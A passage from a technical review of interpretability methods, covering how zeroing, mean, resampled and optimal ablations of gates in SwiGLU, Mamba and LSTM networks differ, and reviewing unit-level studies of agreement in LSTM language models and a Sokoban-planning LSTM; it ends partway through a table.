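This can happen because averaging a curved function's outputs gives a different result from applying the function to the average input. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's weighted sum is 4 on one input and −4 on the other. The silu values are 3.93 and −0.07, which average 1.93, so freezing the gate at its mean after the function leaves it about half open. The weighted sums average 0, and silu(0) = 0, so freezing at the mean before the function sets the neuron's output to zero.

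Zeroing has a similar problem:

| Gate | Value if the zero goes in before the nonlinearity | Value if it goes in after |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus timestep, bias already added | 0.69 | 0 |
| Softplus timestep, bias added later | softplus(bias) | 0 |

Setting a gate's weighted sum to a value has the same effect as setting its output to that value only for SiLU, and only at zero. Setting the weighted sum to 1 gives an output of 0.73 for both SiLU and a sigmoid. If someone tries to hold a sigmoid forget gate fully open by setting its weighted sum to 1 instead of its output, about 4% of the memory will remain after ten steps, rather than all of it. Holding the gate open through the weighted sum requires a value such as 10, which gives an output of 0.99995.

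The timestep gate in Mamba has three places to put a zero. Suppose the learned bias is −4.6 and A is −1:

- A zero before the bias is added leaves a timestep of softplus(−4.6) = 0.01. The state keeps 99% of its content at each step, or about 90% after ten.
- A zero after the bias but before the softplus gives a timestep of 0.69. The state keeps half at each step, or 0.1% after ten.
- A zero after the softplus gives a timestep of 0. The state keeps everything and takes in nothing new.

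The same variable name can refer to edits at different points in the computation. Jiang and Zhang's "delta_zero" inserts a zero before the bias is added in Mamba-2 and after the softplus in Mamba-1.

An edit can also change only part of a gate's range. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) defines three edits that leave the SiLU gate unchanged until its weighted sum passes about 0.88, where the gate's value is 0.62. Beyond that point, one edit sets the gate to zero, another holds it at 0.62, and a third lowers it smoothly. A weighted sum of 5, which normally gives a gate value of 4.97, then gives 0, 0.62 or about 0.01. Capping the gate at 0.62 tests whether the neuron needs large gate values, while setting it to zero also removes the neuron on the inputs where its gate was largest. Without retraining, these two edits would probably do different amounts of damage.

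### Zero, one, the average or a value from another input

Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a component's value can harm a network in two ways. It deletes what the component computed about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network behaves as if it had received a different input or enters a state that never occurred in training. Experimenters usually want to measure only the effect of the deletion.

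According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. This matters even more for gates, because zero is an extreme setting for them. A forget gate set to zero erases the cell state at every step, and a network whose forget gate normally stays between 0.9 and 1 has never run that way. But zero is close to normal for an input gate that is closed most of the time.

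Clamping a sigmoid gate at 1 lets everything through, but 1 has no special meaning for a SiLU gate. For a forget gate that is usually near 1, the clamp is a mild change, but its effect can build up. Suppose new content adds 0.1 to a cell at each step. With the forget gate at 0.9, the content settles at 1. With the gate clamped at 1, it reaches 5 after fifty steps, and the tanh that follows is then so close to its limit that further changes barely affect the output.

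*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes an attention head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing the output removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the deviation. The same reasoning applies to gates. Clamping a gate at its average tests whether the network depends on the gate's response to the input, while clamping it at zero also tests whether the network depends on the gate being open at all.

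The average can itself be an abnormal value. If a forget gate is at 0.98 half the time and at 0.02 the other half, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. In the Mamba models that Jiang and Zhang studied, the timestep gate's values had two peaks in at least 87% of the combinations of layer and token type, although a stricter test confirmed this in only 42% of combinations in the largest Mamba-2 model. For such a gate, the most common value is safer than the average, or the experimenter can clamp the gate at each peak in turn.

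A **resampled value** is the gate's value on a randomly chosen input, so it is one the gate has actually taken. The results vary with the draw, so an experimenter needs many draws. When comparing two conditions, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each replacement once and uses it in both, so that random variation between draws doesn't look like a difference between the conditions.

The patched value can come from a second input chosen to differ from the first in one respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The two inputs must match token by token, which is easy to arrange with short templates but often impossible with ordinary text. The patched value also carries information about everything the two inputs share, so Li and Janson count this as only a partial ablation.

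Patching from a chosen input can push activations outside their normal range, as can zeros and averages. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this problem with zeros and averages as its reason for preferring patching. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how patching can cause it, using two units whose normal values fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind will always produce some abnormal states unless the normal states fill a box, meaning that each unit can take any value in its range regardless of the other units'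 values.

Gates often work together, so patching one of them is likely to produce a combination of values that never normally occurs, even if each value is normal on its own. Suppose an LSTM cell normally either stores its content, with a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.05, or overwrites it, with those values swapped. Patching the forget gate from a storing run into an overwriting one leaves both gates at 0.95, so the cell adds new content to the old instead of replacing it.

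Grant and colleagues call an abnormal state harmless if later layers respond to it just as they would to a normal one, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

**A learned value.** Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. No replacement value chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing. For a single sigmoid gate, the experimenter can search by clamping the gate at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and plotting the loss. The rise in loss at the lowest point on the curve estimates the damage from losing the gate's information, and the rest of the curve shows how sensitive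 the network is to the gate's level.

Some methods instead learn a replacement that changes the output as much as possible, so their results need the opposite interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a network's state to copy from another input. On one benchmark, it scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. When they intervened just before the output, most of this excess disappeared if they changed only the training objective, to match the effect that the network itself produces. De Cao and colleagues also rewarded larger effects when they trained masks to flip an LSTM's verbs, so the same caution applies to their results.

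### How much the choice changes the result

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared these methods in three language models and one image model. They edited the individual numbers in each attention head's output, before the output weights are applied. None of these numbers is a gate. The researchers replaced a random 10% of them, then 20%, and so on, with zero, the average, the most common value (which they call peak ablation) or values from random inputs.

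In Mistral 7B, the intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of the numbers replaced, accuracy was 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the average, 48.0% with zero, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampled values. The order was the same in the other two language models, OPT and RoBERTa. In the image model, the first three replacement methods were statistically indistinguishable. With 90% of the numbers replaced, zero did best of those three in RoBERTa.

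Resampling might have done less damage if the values had come from other ordinary documents instead of strings of random characters, random tokens and text that OPT had generated. The experiment also combined values from unrelated inputs across half of the units, which is a far larger disturbance than resampling one unit.

The other three methods differed little because most of the activations were spread symmetrically around zero, so zero, the average and the most common value were nearly the same. Later work supports this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the same units with zeros and with averages, and compared the drops in grammatical accuracy. The two sets of drops had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose units average close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose unit averages are often well away from zero.

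*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference between zeros and averages in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems with zeros lowered the score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. The two methods may still differ on other heads. In a pilot on a smaller reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that averages often failed to separate groups of heads that zeroing, its main method, was meant to distinguish.

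Li and Janson found a much larger difference when they removed single attention heads and feed-forward blocks from GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the average. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. The choice of value also affected which components seemed important. Li and Janson used the ranking from a carefully matched second input as the standard, and the rankings from zeros, averages and the best constant correlated with it at 0.59, 0.83 and 0.91.

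None of these comparisons edited a gate. If the explanation based on typical values is right, gates should be closer to the bad case than to the good one, since a sigmoid gate is never centred on zero and a forget gate has to stay near 1 in a cell that stores anything. Someone who clamps such a gate only at zero could easily measure ten times the damage caused by losing its information. Measuring the damage with the gate clamped at its average as well takes one more run.

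### One time step or all of them

In a recurrent network, the effect of a clamp also depends on how long it lasts. A forget gate held at 0.9 for ten steps keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of a memory. A gate held at 0.5 keeps about 0.1%, and a gate held at 1 keeps the whole memory. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) expresses this as a timescale, T = −1/ln f, the number of steps it takes for a memory to fall to 37% of its original size. T is 1.4 steps for a gate at 0.5, 9.5 for one at 0.9 and 99.5 for one at 0.99.

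Editing the gate at a single step changes the memory much less than clamping it at every step, unless the new value is zero. With the same ten steps at 0.9, changing one step to 1 raises the amount kept from 35% to 39%, and changing it to 0.5 lowers the amount to 19%. Changing it to 0 erases the memory completely, as clamping every step at zero would.

The two kinds of edit still differ in what else they affect. Unrolling the LSTM's update shows that the cell's content is a sum of everything it has ever taken in, where each item has been multiplied by all the forget gates since:

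c_t = Σ_k (f_{k+1} · f_{k+2} · … · f_t) · i_k · c̃_k

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for the decay in Mamba-2. Changing the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.5 at step s multiplies the contribution of every input before step s by 0.56 and leaves later contributions, including the one at step s, unchanged. Changing it at every step multiplies the contribution of an input from k steps earlier by 0.56 to the power k, so old inputs are almost entirely erased while recent ones remain. A single-step edit can therefore show when the network relies on its memory. If erasing a cell just before the verb breaks subject-verb agreement, but erasing it just before the subject doesn't, the cell was probably storing information that entered between those two points.

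These formulas assume that the other gates keep their values, but in practice those gates soon respond to the edit. To measure only the forget gate's direct effect on the cell, an experimenter has to record all the other gate values in an unedited run and restore them during the edited run.

Clamping a forget gate at its average value can make memories last longer, because it removes the resets. If a gate is at 1 for nine steps and at 0 for one, the cell keeps nothing from before the reset, but a clamp at the average of 0.9 keeps 35% over the same ten steps. A constant gate at the average always keeps at least as much over those steps as the varying gate it replaces. The timescale that *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* estimates from average gate values has the same bias toward longer memory.

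### Four edits to a gated memory

Kavuncu and Hafez (2026, *LSTM-UT*) made several of these edits in one network and included a control that changes how the results should be interpreted. Their network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, with an added LSTM-style memory that carries information from one repeat to the next. The task uses Rule 30, a simple procedure that turns one row of 64 bits into another. The network computes a series of rows, one per repeat, and then has to reproduce an earlier row.

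Kavuncu and Hafez edited six trained models, three that had learned to run for up to 12 steps and three for up to 20. They made each edit only at the point where the network answers the question, and applied it to the entire memory at once:

- **Zeroing** set the stored content to zero. The network then updated and read its memory as usual.
- **Freezing** skipped the memory's update during the answer. This has the same effect as forcing every forget gate to 1 and every input gate to 0.
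- **Closing the output gate** let the memory update but stopped the network from reading it.
- **Swapping** replaced the stored content with the content from a different input.

Only freezing and closing the output gate are gate edits. Zeroing and swapping change the gated signal.

| Edit | Rows recalled perfectly, 12-step models | Rows recalled perfectly, 20-step models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 67.6% |
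| Content zeroed | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Memory frozen | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Output gate closed | 3.3% | 0.2% |

The two gate edits damaged the network's ability to answer at all, so they are weaker evidence that it relies on its memory than these figures suggest. Kavuncu and Hafez also asked for the current row, which the network has just computed and doesn't need to remember. It still got 99% of the bits right with the content zeroed, but only 75% to 93% with the memory frozen or the output gate closed. Because the gate edits didn't isolate memory, there is no way to tell how much of the fall from 86.3% to 3.3% was due to forgetting.

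The equations suggest why zeroing was less disruptive. The block adds o · tanh(c) to its running state at every repeat, and later computation depends on that term. After zeroing, the input gate writes new content before the read, so the term stays close to its usual value. Closing the output gate removes the term.

A single-step edit in another set of models, which Kavuncu and Hafez trained only to keep computing new rows, supports this. They skipped the memory read at one repeat and then let the network continue normally. At repeat 60, no row was completely correct in any of the 15 models, which covered three kinds of memory. The stored content was intact, and the models still got 88% to 100% of the bits right at the repeat where the read was skipped. The error appeared at the next repeat, which was not edited.

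Swapping gave the clearest evidence about what the memory holds. If the memory stores an earlier row, a network processing input A with the memory from input B should answer with B's row. In one of the 20-step models, when asked for the row from two steps back, the answer matched B's row exactly for 99.6% of inputs. In every model, the swap changed the answers for some rows but not for others, which shows that the network keeps some earlier rows in its running state instead. The swap did little general harm, since accuracy on bits where A's and B's rows agreed fell by at most 4.5 points in five of the six models and by 9.4 in the sixth.

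The swap locates the stored rows but doesn't test the gates. To test the gates, an experimenter would have to record their values in B's run and insert them into A's run while leaving A's stored content in place.

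## Single-unit edits in LSTM networks

The most studied LSTM in this literature is the one that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text and released in 2018. Lakretz and colleagues silenced its units one at a time in 2019, and four later studies examined it in other ways, so it shows how well claims about units and gates hold up across methods. Most of these experiments edited whole units, and their evidence about gates comes mainly from activations and connection weights.

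### Two units out of 1,300

The network reads the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and passes if it gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second noun, which linguists call an attractor when its number differs from the subject's, makes the task difficult.

Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, matter most. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

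| Start of the sentence | Intact | 776 silenced | 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
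| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy | 100 | – | – |

Unit 776 matters only after plural subjects and unit 988 only after singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Easy sentences, with nothing or only an adverb or two between subject and verb, were unaffected. Accuracy fell by 17 to 20 points when three words came between subject and verb, even with no noun among them, so an attractor isn't essential for damage.

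The other 1,298 units serve as a control, and silencing any one of them did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance in the hard conditions. This is a much stronger comparison than a handful of random sets. On a mixed set of natural sentences, silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so testing only on those sentences would have missed the singular unit.

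A silenced cell still updates its state, so it can store a value that is unavailable to the rest of the network. Every gate in the layer, including the silenced cell's own gates, also loses one of its inputs. The result therefore doesn't show which gates are responsible for the effect.

### How the gates seem to work

Lakretz and colleagues first worked out what a cell would have to do to carry a subject's grammatical number to the verb. At the subject, the forget gate should close to clear old content, and the input gate should open to store the number. Between the subject and the verb, the forget gate should stay open (at 1) and the input gate closed (at 0). The output gate should open just before the verb.

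The average gate activity of units 776 and 988 closely matched this. The singular unit's input gate opened for singular subjects, and the plural unit's opened for plural ones. The one difference was that the input gates stayed partly open for a word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this helps with compound nouns such as "the bus drivers", where the second noun determines the number.

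To find what controls when these gates open, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model on the outputs of all the units to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure. The model explained 85% of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. Silencing these units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than silencing random groups of the same size did, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052 across five tests.

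The activity of one member of the group, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly, even when other nouns and verbs come in between. The unit's connections to the two number units are extreme. The table gives them as z-scores, in standard deviations from the average incoming connection.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
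| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values. When the unit turns negative after the verb, the weights push both sets of gates in the opposite directions.

A weight 16 standard deviations from the average is probably not an accident, but its z-score doesn't show that it determines the gate's value. That value depends on a sum over 650 outputs, the current word and a bias, and the z-score only compares one term with the others. Lakretz and colleagues didn't cut these connections to test whether they determine the gate's value.

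Forcing unit 776's input gate open at "car" in "the boys near the car" could test the account directly. If the gate normally blocks the attractor, accuracy should fall on this sentence but not on "the boys near the cars", where the second noun is also plural. Silencing the whole unit lowers accuracy on both. None of the studies of this network described here ran the gate test.

### Following the subject's number

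Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used the same network and the same sentences, but began without deleting anything. They measured how much the subject's number contributes to the choice of verb, and divided that contribution among the routes it could take:

1. Define q as the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's score.
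2. Make a subject without number by averaging the network's input vectors for, say, "boy" and "boys".
3. Move from this neutral subject to the real one in small steps, and at each step compute the slope of q with respect to the subject's vector. The average slope times the distance moved gives the total change in q.
4. Split each slope among the routes from subject to verb. By the chain rule, a route's share is the product of the slopes along it. If one route has slopes of 2 and 3 and another has slopes of 1 and −4, they contribute 6 and −4, and the total is 2.
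5. Rank the routes by their contributions.

In a phrase like "the boys near the car", the subject's grammatical number can reach the verb by 6,946 routes through the network. The same route ranked first in every condition. On this route, the information enters the first layer's cell as new content, passes through that cell's output into the second layer's cell, again as new content, and stays there until the verb. The route carried 10% of all positive contributions after singular subjects and 5% after plural ones, compared with about 0.014% per route under an even split. With no words between subject and verb, there are only 16 routes, and this one carried 47% after singular subjects and 33% after plural ones.

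Gates act as multipliers on this route. In the LSTM's update, c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t, the slope of the cell is i_t with respect to its new content and f_t with respect to its old content. A closed input gate at the subject, or a closed forget gate at any later word, would therefore reduce the route's contribution to zero. The subject's number, however, travels along this route as content. Routes on which the number changes a gate's value are counted separately, and each contributes less. This fits poorly with the singular unit's input gate, which opens only for singular subjects and so carries number information too. But the main route accounts for at most 10% of the positive contributions on these sentences, so the routes through gates could still carry a good deal in total.

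Lu and colleagues divided the contribution of the final part of the route among the 650 cells of the second layer. Two cells contributed far more than the rest, and they were the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found using a very different method. These cells, units 776 and 988, are neurons 125 and 337 respectively within the layer, though the paper lists the pairs in the wrong order.

### Holding every gate at its average

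Lu and colleagues also ran the intervention closest to a gate edit on this network. They let a few values respond to the sentence and fixed the rest at their averages, reasoning that zeros would stop the sigmoid gates from functioning. In the second, third and fourth rows of the table, they fixed every input, forget and output gate in both layers, along with the candidates (the new content) from all unlisted words. In the last two rows, the gates are free. The figures are percent accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car", with the subject's grammatical number given first.

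| What responds to the sentence | Sing., sing. | Sing., plural | Plural, sing. | Plural, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 |
| Only the subject's candidates | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 |
| Only both nouns' candidates | 93 | 64 | 40 | 76 |
| Only the second noun's candidates | 77 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Everything except the subject's candidates | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| Everything except the second noun's candidates | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |

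The intact network did worse on the hard conditions here than in the study by Lakretz and colleagues, so the rows are best compared with one another rather than with that study's results.

With all the gates fixed and only the subject let through, the network was right about 70% of the time, so much of the number information reaches the verb even when no gate responds to the particular sentence. When the second noun (the attractor) was also let through, with the gates still fixed, average accuracy on the two mismatched conditions fell from 72% to 52%, compared with 77% for the intact network. This is roughly what one would expect if responsive gates help to keep the attractor out.

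The support is weaker than it looks. On sentences with an extra adverb, the score in the same comparison fell from about 70% to 63%, while the intact network scored 92%. The clamp also froze the candidates from all the other words, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the gates. The notation gives each gate a separate value at each word, which suggests that each word position had its own average. If so, the fixed gates would still have opened at the subject and closed afterwards, since every sentence follows the same template. The clamp would then have removed only the variation between sentences, leaving the basic schedule of opening and closing untested. It was also applied to all 3,900 gating units together, so the result doesn't show what any single unit does.

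The last row is the most surprising. Blocking the attractor's content raised accuracy on "the boy near the cars" from the normal 74% to 94%, so the attractor does interfere somewhere in the network. Lakretz and colleagues had noticed that units 776 and 988 nearly always hold the right grammatical number even when the network picks the wrong verb, and suspected interference from other units.

### Do the two units matter in short sentences?

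Lakretz and colleagues concluded that units 776 and 988 specialise in long-distance agreement, because the network still handled easy sentences after losing either one. Lu and colleagues disagree, because in their analysis both units also rank above at least 97% of the other cells in short sentences. They call the two units the only neurons important for short-range agreement.

An experiment from the year before conflicts with the second half of that claim. The ten other units that Lakretz and colleagues identified by their output weights also encode number, but they switch as soon as a new noun arrives, so they help only at short range. Silencing all ten, with or without 776 and 988, hurt performance on every type of easy sentence significantly more than silencing random sets of the same size did (1,000 sets, p < 0.01). If 776 and 988 were the only important units at short range, silencing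 the other ten should not have had this effect.

The random sets are a weak control because most units have little connection to verbs, and intervening on units that do would be expected to cause a larger drop. A fairer comparison would use units with equally large output weights that don't separate singular from plural. Lakretz and colleagues also don't report the size of the drop. Still, this result is evidence from an intervention, while the claim about "only" two neurons comes from ranking contributions along a single route.

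The first half of the claim may still be right, because Lu and colleagues measured a difference in scores, which can reveal changes that accuracy near 100% hides. Most likely, units 776 and 988 contribute in short sentences, but the network can do without either one there because the ten short-range units supply the same information. A useful missing experiment would be to silence 776 and 988 together, leave the ten short-range units alone, and measure the score difference on easy sentences.

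### What zero means to a number unit

The two studies also differ on whether each unit handles one grammatical number or both. Setting unit 776 to zero hurts performance only when the subject is plural, but Lu and colleagues found that both units contribute whether the subject is singular or plural. They suggest that zero may not be a neutral value. The activations support this, because each unit stores a strongly negative value for its own number and a value nearer zero for the other.

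Suppose that unit 776 adds 2 to the plural verb's lead after a plural subject and nothing after a singular one, while unit 988 subtracts 2 after a singular subject and nothing after a plural one. Silencing 776 in a singular sentence has no effect because the unit already adds nothing there. The other method compares the singular sentence with one that has a neutral subject, where 776 adds 1 and 988 subtracts 1. Changing the neutral subject to a singular one takes 776 from 1 to 0 and 988 from −1 to −2. Each unit reduces the plural verb's lead by 1, so each gets half the credit. Both methods are correct about these two units, and they differ only in what they compare the sentence with.

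Silencing unit 776 after a plural subject is spoofing, because it inserts roughly the value the unit would have after a singular subject. Some of the fall from 92.0% to 48.0% may come from this false signal, and holding the unit at its average instead would help show how much.

De Cao and colleagues provide a further hint by learning replacement values that flip the verb. In their preprint, when they edited units at every step, the values for unit 776 were −1.00 for one direction of the flip and 0.52 for the other, and those for unit 988 were −1.00 and 0.19. Their training rewarded large effects, so these aren't neutral values either, but they show that a unit can influence the verb in both directions when the edit isn't restricted to zero. All 25 runs used unit 776, and 44% used unit 988. All 25 also used units 79 and 498, which are in the first layer, where silencing single units had revealed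 nothing.

### Twenty Italian networks

A result from one network might be a fluke, and English is awkward for this test because its plural verbs look the same as infinitives. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the work in Italian with 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights.

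This time, silencing a single unit did not reduce any network to chance. In the Italian network that Gulordava and colleagues released, the most important unit was 815. Silencing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Unit 815 stores a positive value for plural and a negative one for singular. Because zero lies between these values, the argument about neutral values would predict that silencing the unit affects both plural and singular subjects, as it did. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit held number across the attractor in the same general way, and seven of those used this two-sided code.

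The researchers then silenced the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. Average accuracy for plural subjects fell to chance (50%) after two units and to around 10% as they silenced more. At that point the networks chose the singular verb about nine times out of ten instead of guessing evenly, so singular seems to be their default.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had already reached a similar conclusion about the English network without deleting anything. They split every activation into a part from a chosen phrase and a part from everything else, including the network's learned biases, and tracked both through the gates to the output. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs didn't.

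The English ablations don't fully support a singular default. If singular were simply the default, ablating the singular unit should do little harm, but it reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. Lakretz and colleagues in 2019 and Lu and colleagues suspected that plural was the default in English, because plural verb forms are more common. The evidence for a singular default in Italian is much stronger than the evidence for either default in English.

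The Italian study also tested the storage account without editing the network. If a network can store only one grammatical number over a long distance, it should fail when it has to store two. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the number of "boy" for "knows" while it stores the number of "farmer" for "watches". As predicted, the Italian network did worst on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, and it scored below chance there. The 61 Italian students who took a similar test also found the inner verb harder, but stayed above chance. The network's failure supports a small, shared store, although it doesn't show which gates control access to it.

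### Gender in Italian and French

Italian adjectives also agree with nouns in gender, and the same 20 networks also handled this with a few units. Silencing the top three units reduced average accuracy to 56% for masculine nouns with a feminine attractor and to 52% for the reverse, with no sign of a default gender.

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, found individual units that were critical for gender agreement in French. They trained eight LSTMs of the same size and silenced each network's 1,300 units one at a time, testing whether the network preferred "bleue" to "bleu" after "la robe avec le sac est" ("the dress with the bag is"). The abstract gives a range of one to five critical units per network, but the list of individual networks shows one to three, all in the second layer. Silencing one could lower accuracy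 by more than 40% when a noun of the other gender came between the subject and the adjective.

In the network that Sukumaran and colleagues describe most fully, unit 1098 handled gender in general, unit 870 handled the gender of plural nouns, and unit 958 tracked sentence structure, much like unit 1150 in the English network. They again plotted these units' input and forget gates without editing them.

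The damage fell mainly on feminine nouns. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as support for Jumelet and colleagues' idea that a network builds default categories into its weights and uses dedicated units for the exceptions. If so, a category that survives every single-unit edit could be a default, or it could be spread across several units. The Italian networks needed dedicated units for both genders, which suggests that LSTMs don't necessarily learn a default.

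A unit counted as critical if silencing it brought accuracy more than three standard deviations below the average for all the silenced units. If the effects followed a bell curve, about two of any 1,300 units would meet this criterion by chance in each condition. The case for the French gender units therefore depends on the size of the drops and on the same units reappearing across sentence types, and both are convincing for units 870, 958 and 1098.

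Specific effects like these also become harder to see as the edited set grows. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which examined transformers, found that removing the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar benchmark by 5.34%, against 0.97% for random units. With 5% removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage would have occurred with random units too.

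### Units with long memories

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, looked for memory in the English LSTM without choosing a task such as number or gender in advance. They gave the network the second half of a long sentence from *Anna Karenina*, preceded either by its real first half or by an unrelated passage. Since the second half was identical in both cases, any difference in a unit's activity there had to come from what it retained of the preceding text. They defined a unit's timescale as the time this difference took to fall by half.

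Of the 635 second-layer units whose timescales could be measured, about 70% had timescales below three words and only about 13% had timescales above seven. Unit 1150 had a timescale of around seven words. The two number units had timescales of only about three, which seems short for units that carry a number across a phrase, but the swap took place at ", and", where one clause had finished and probably no subject still needed a verb. A gated memory has no single timescale, because the forget gate can hold content for as long as it is needed and then drop it.

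Chien and colleagues then identified two groups of units by their connections to other units' input and forget gates. Nine "controllers" formed a tightly connected core with strong connections to gates, and ten "integrators" had long timescales but unremarkable connections. The researchers silenced each group, measured the change in the probability of the correct next word over 100 batches of text, and compared it with the change after silencing the same number of random units. The table gives the difference between the two changes, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A negative value means that silencing the group did more damage than silencing random units.

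| Group silenced | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine controllers | −4.85 | 0.67 |
| Ten integrators | 2.50 | −0.34 |

Averaged over the whole text, removing the integrators did less harm than removing random units, but it did slightly more harm at the ends of sentences, where the most context has built up. Judged by the overall average alone, these units would have ranked among the least important in the layer.

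The sentence-end effect is small, however, and its p-value of 0.017 describes variation between batches of text, so it doesn't show how the integrators would compare with a different random choice of ten units. The large effect of the controllers is more certain, but the experiment didn't show how much of it comes from the gates. These units were chosen for their influence on gates, but silencing them also removes their direct contribution to the output, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. Chien and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. In a smaller LSTM and in a GRU, units with longer timescales didn't have a greater number of strong connections to gates.

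### A network that plans its moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a gated recurrent network. It studies an LSTM trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each channel is a map of the grid with one value per square, so editing one channel changes many values at once.

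Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them hold the plan. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the network will later push a box to the right. To test this, they set the previous output of the chosen channels to zero before each step and let the network recompute them from its current input. This is less disruptive than silencing a channel, because it removes only the information carried over from earlier steps.

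| Channels reset | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

With equal numbers of channels, resetting path channels did about four times as much damage. The experiment didn't match the groups' activity levels, so these may still differ.

Taufeeque and colleagues also wrote new values into the channels to make the player take a different action, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Earlier researchers had done the same with probes trained to read the plan from the network's activity.

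| What the edit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move for the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The first two rows are close to the output, so high scores there show little about planning. For boxes, the channels scored higher than the probe, but by less than the combined margins of error. They did clearly better for the player's own movements, where the probe seems to have relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Even there, editing the channels worked only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to including moves on which the player was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels don't affect the choice.

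### The Sokoban network's unusual gates

Both sets of experiments changed channel outputs. For the gates, the network's equations need a careful look, because its letters don't mean what they do in an ordinary LSTM:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · j_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here f and j are sigmoids, while i and o use tanh and range from −1 to 1. Therefore j is the usual input gate and i is the candidate content, although Taufeeque and colleagues call all four gates. The output gate, o, can be negative, so it can reverse a signal as well as block it. When a planned path runs into a wall, o turns negative there, and the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it.

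In the first of the three rounds before each move, Taufeeque and colleagues held each of these quantities at its average for all channels in all layers.

| Held at its average | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 2.66% |
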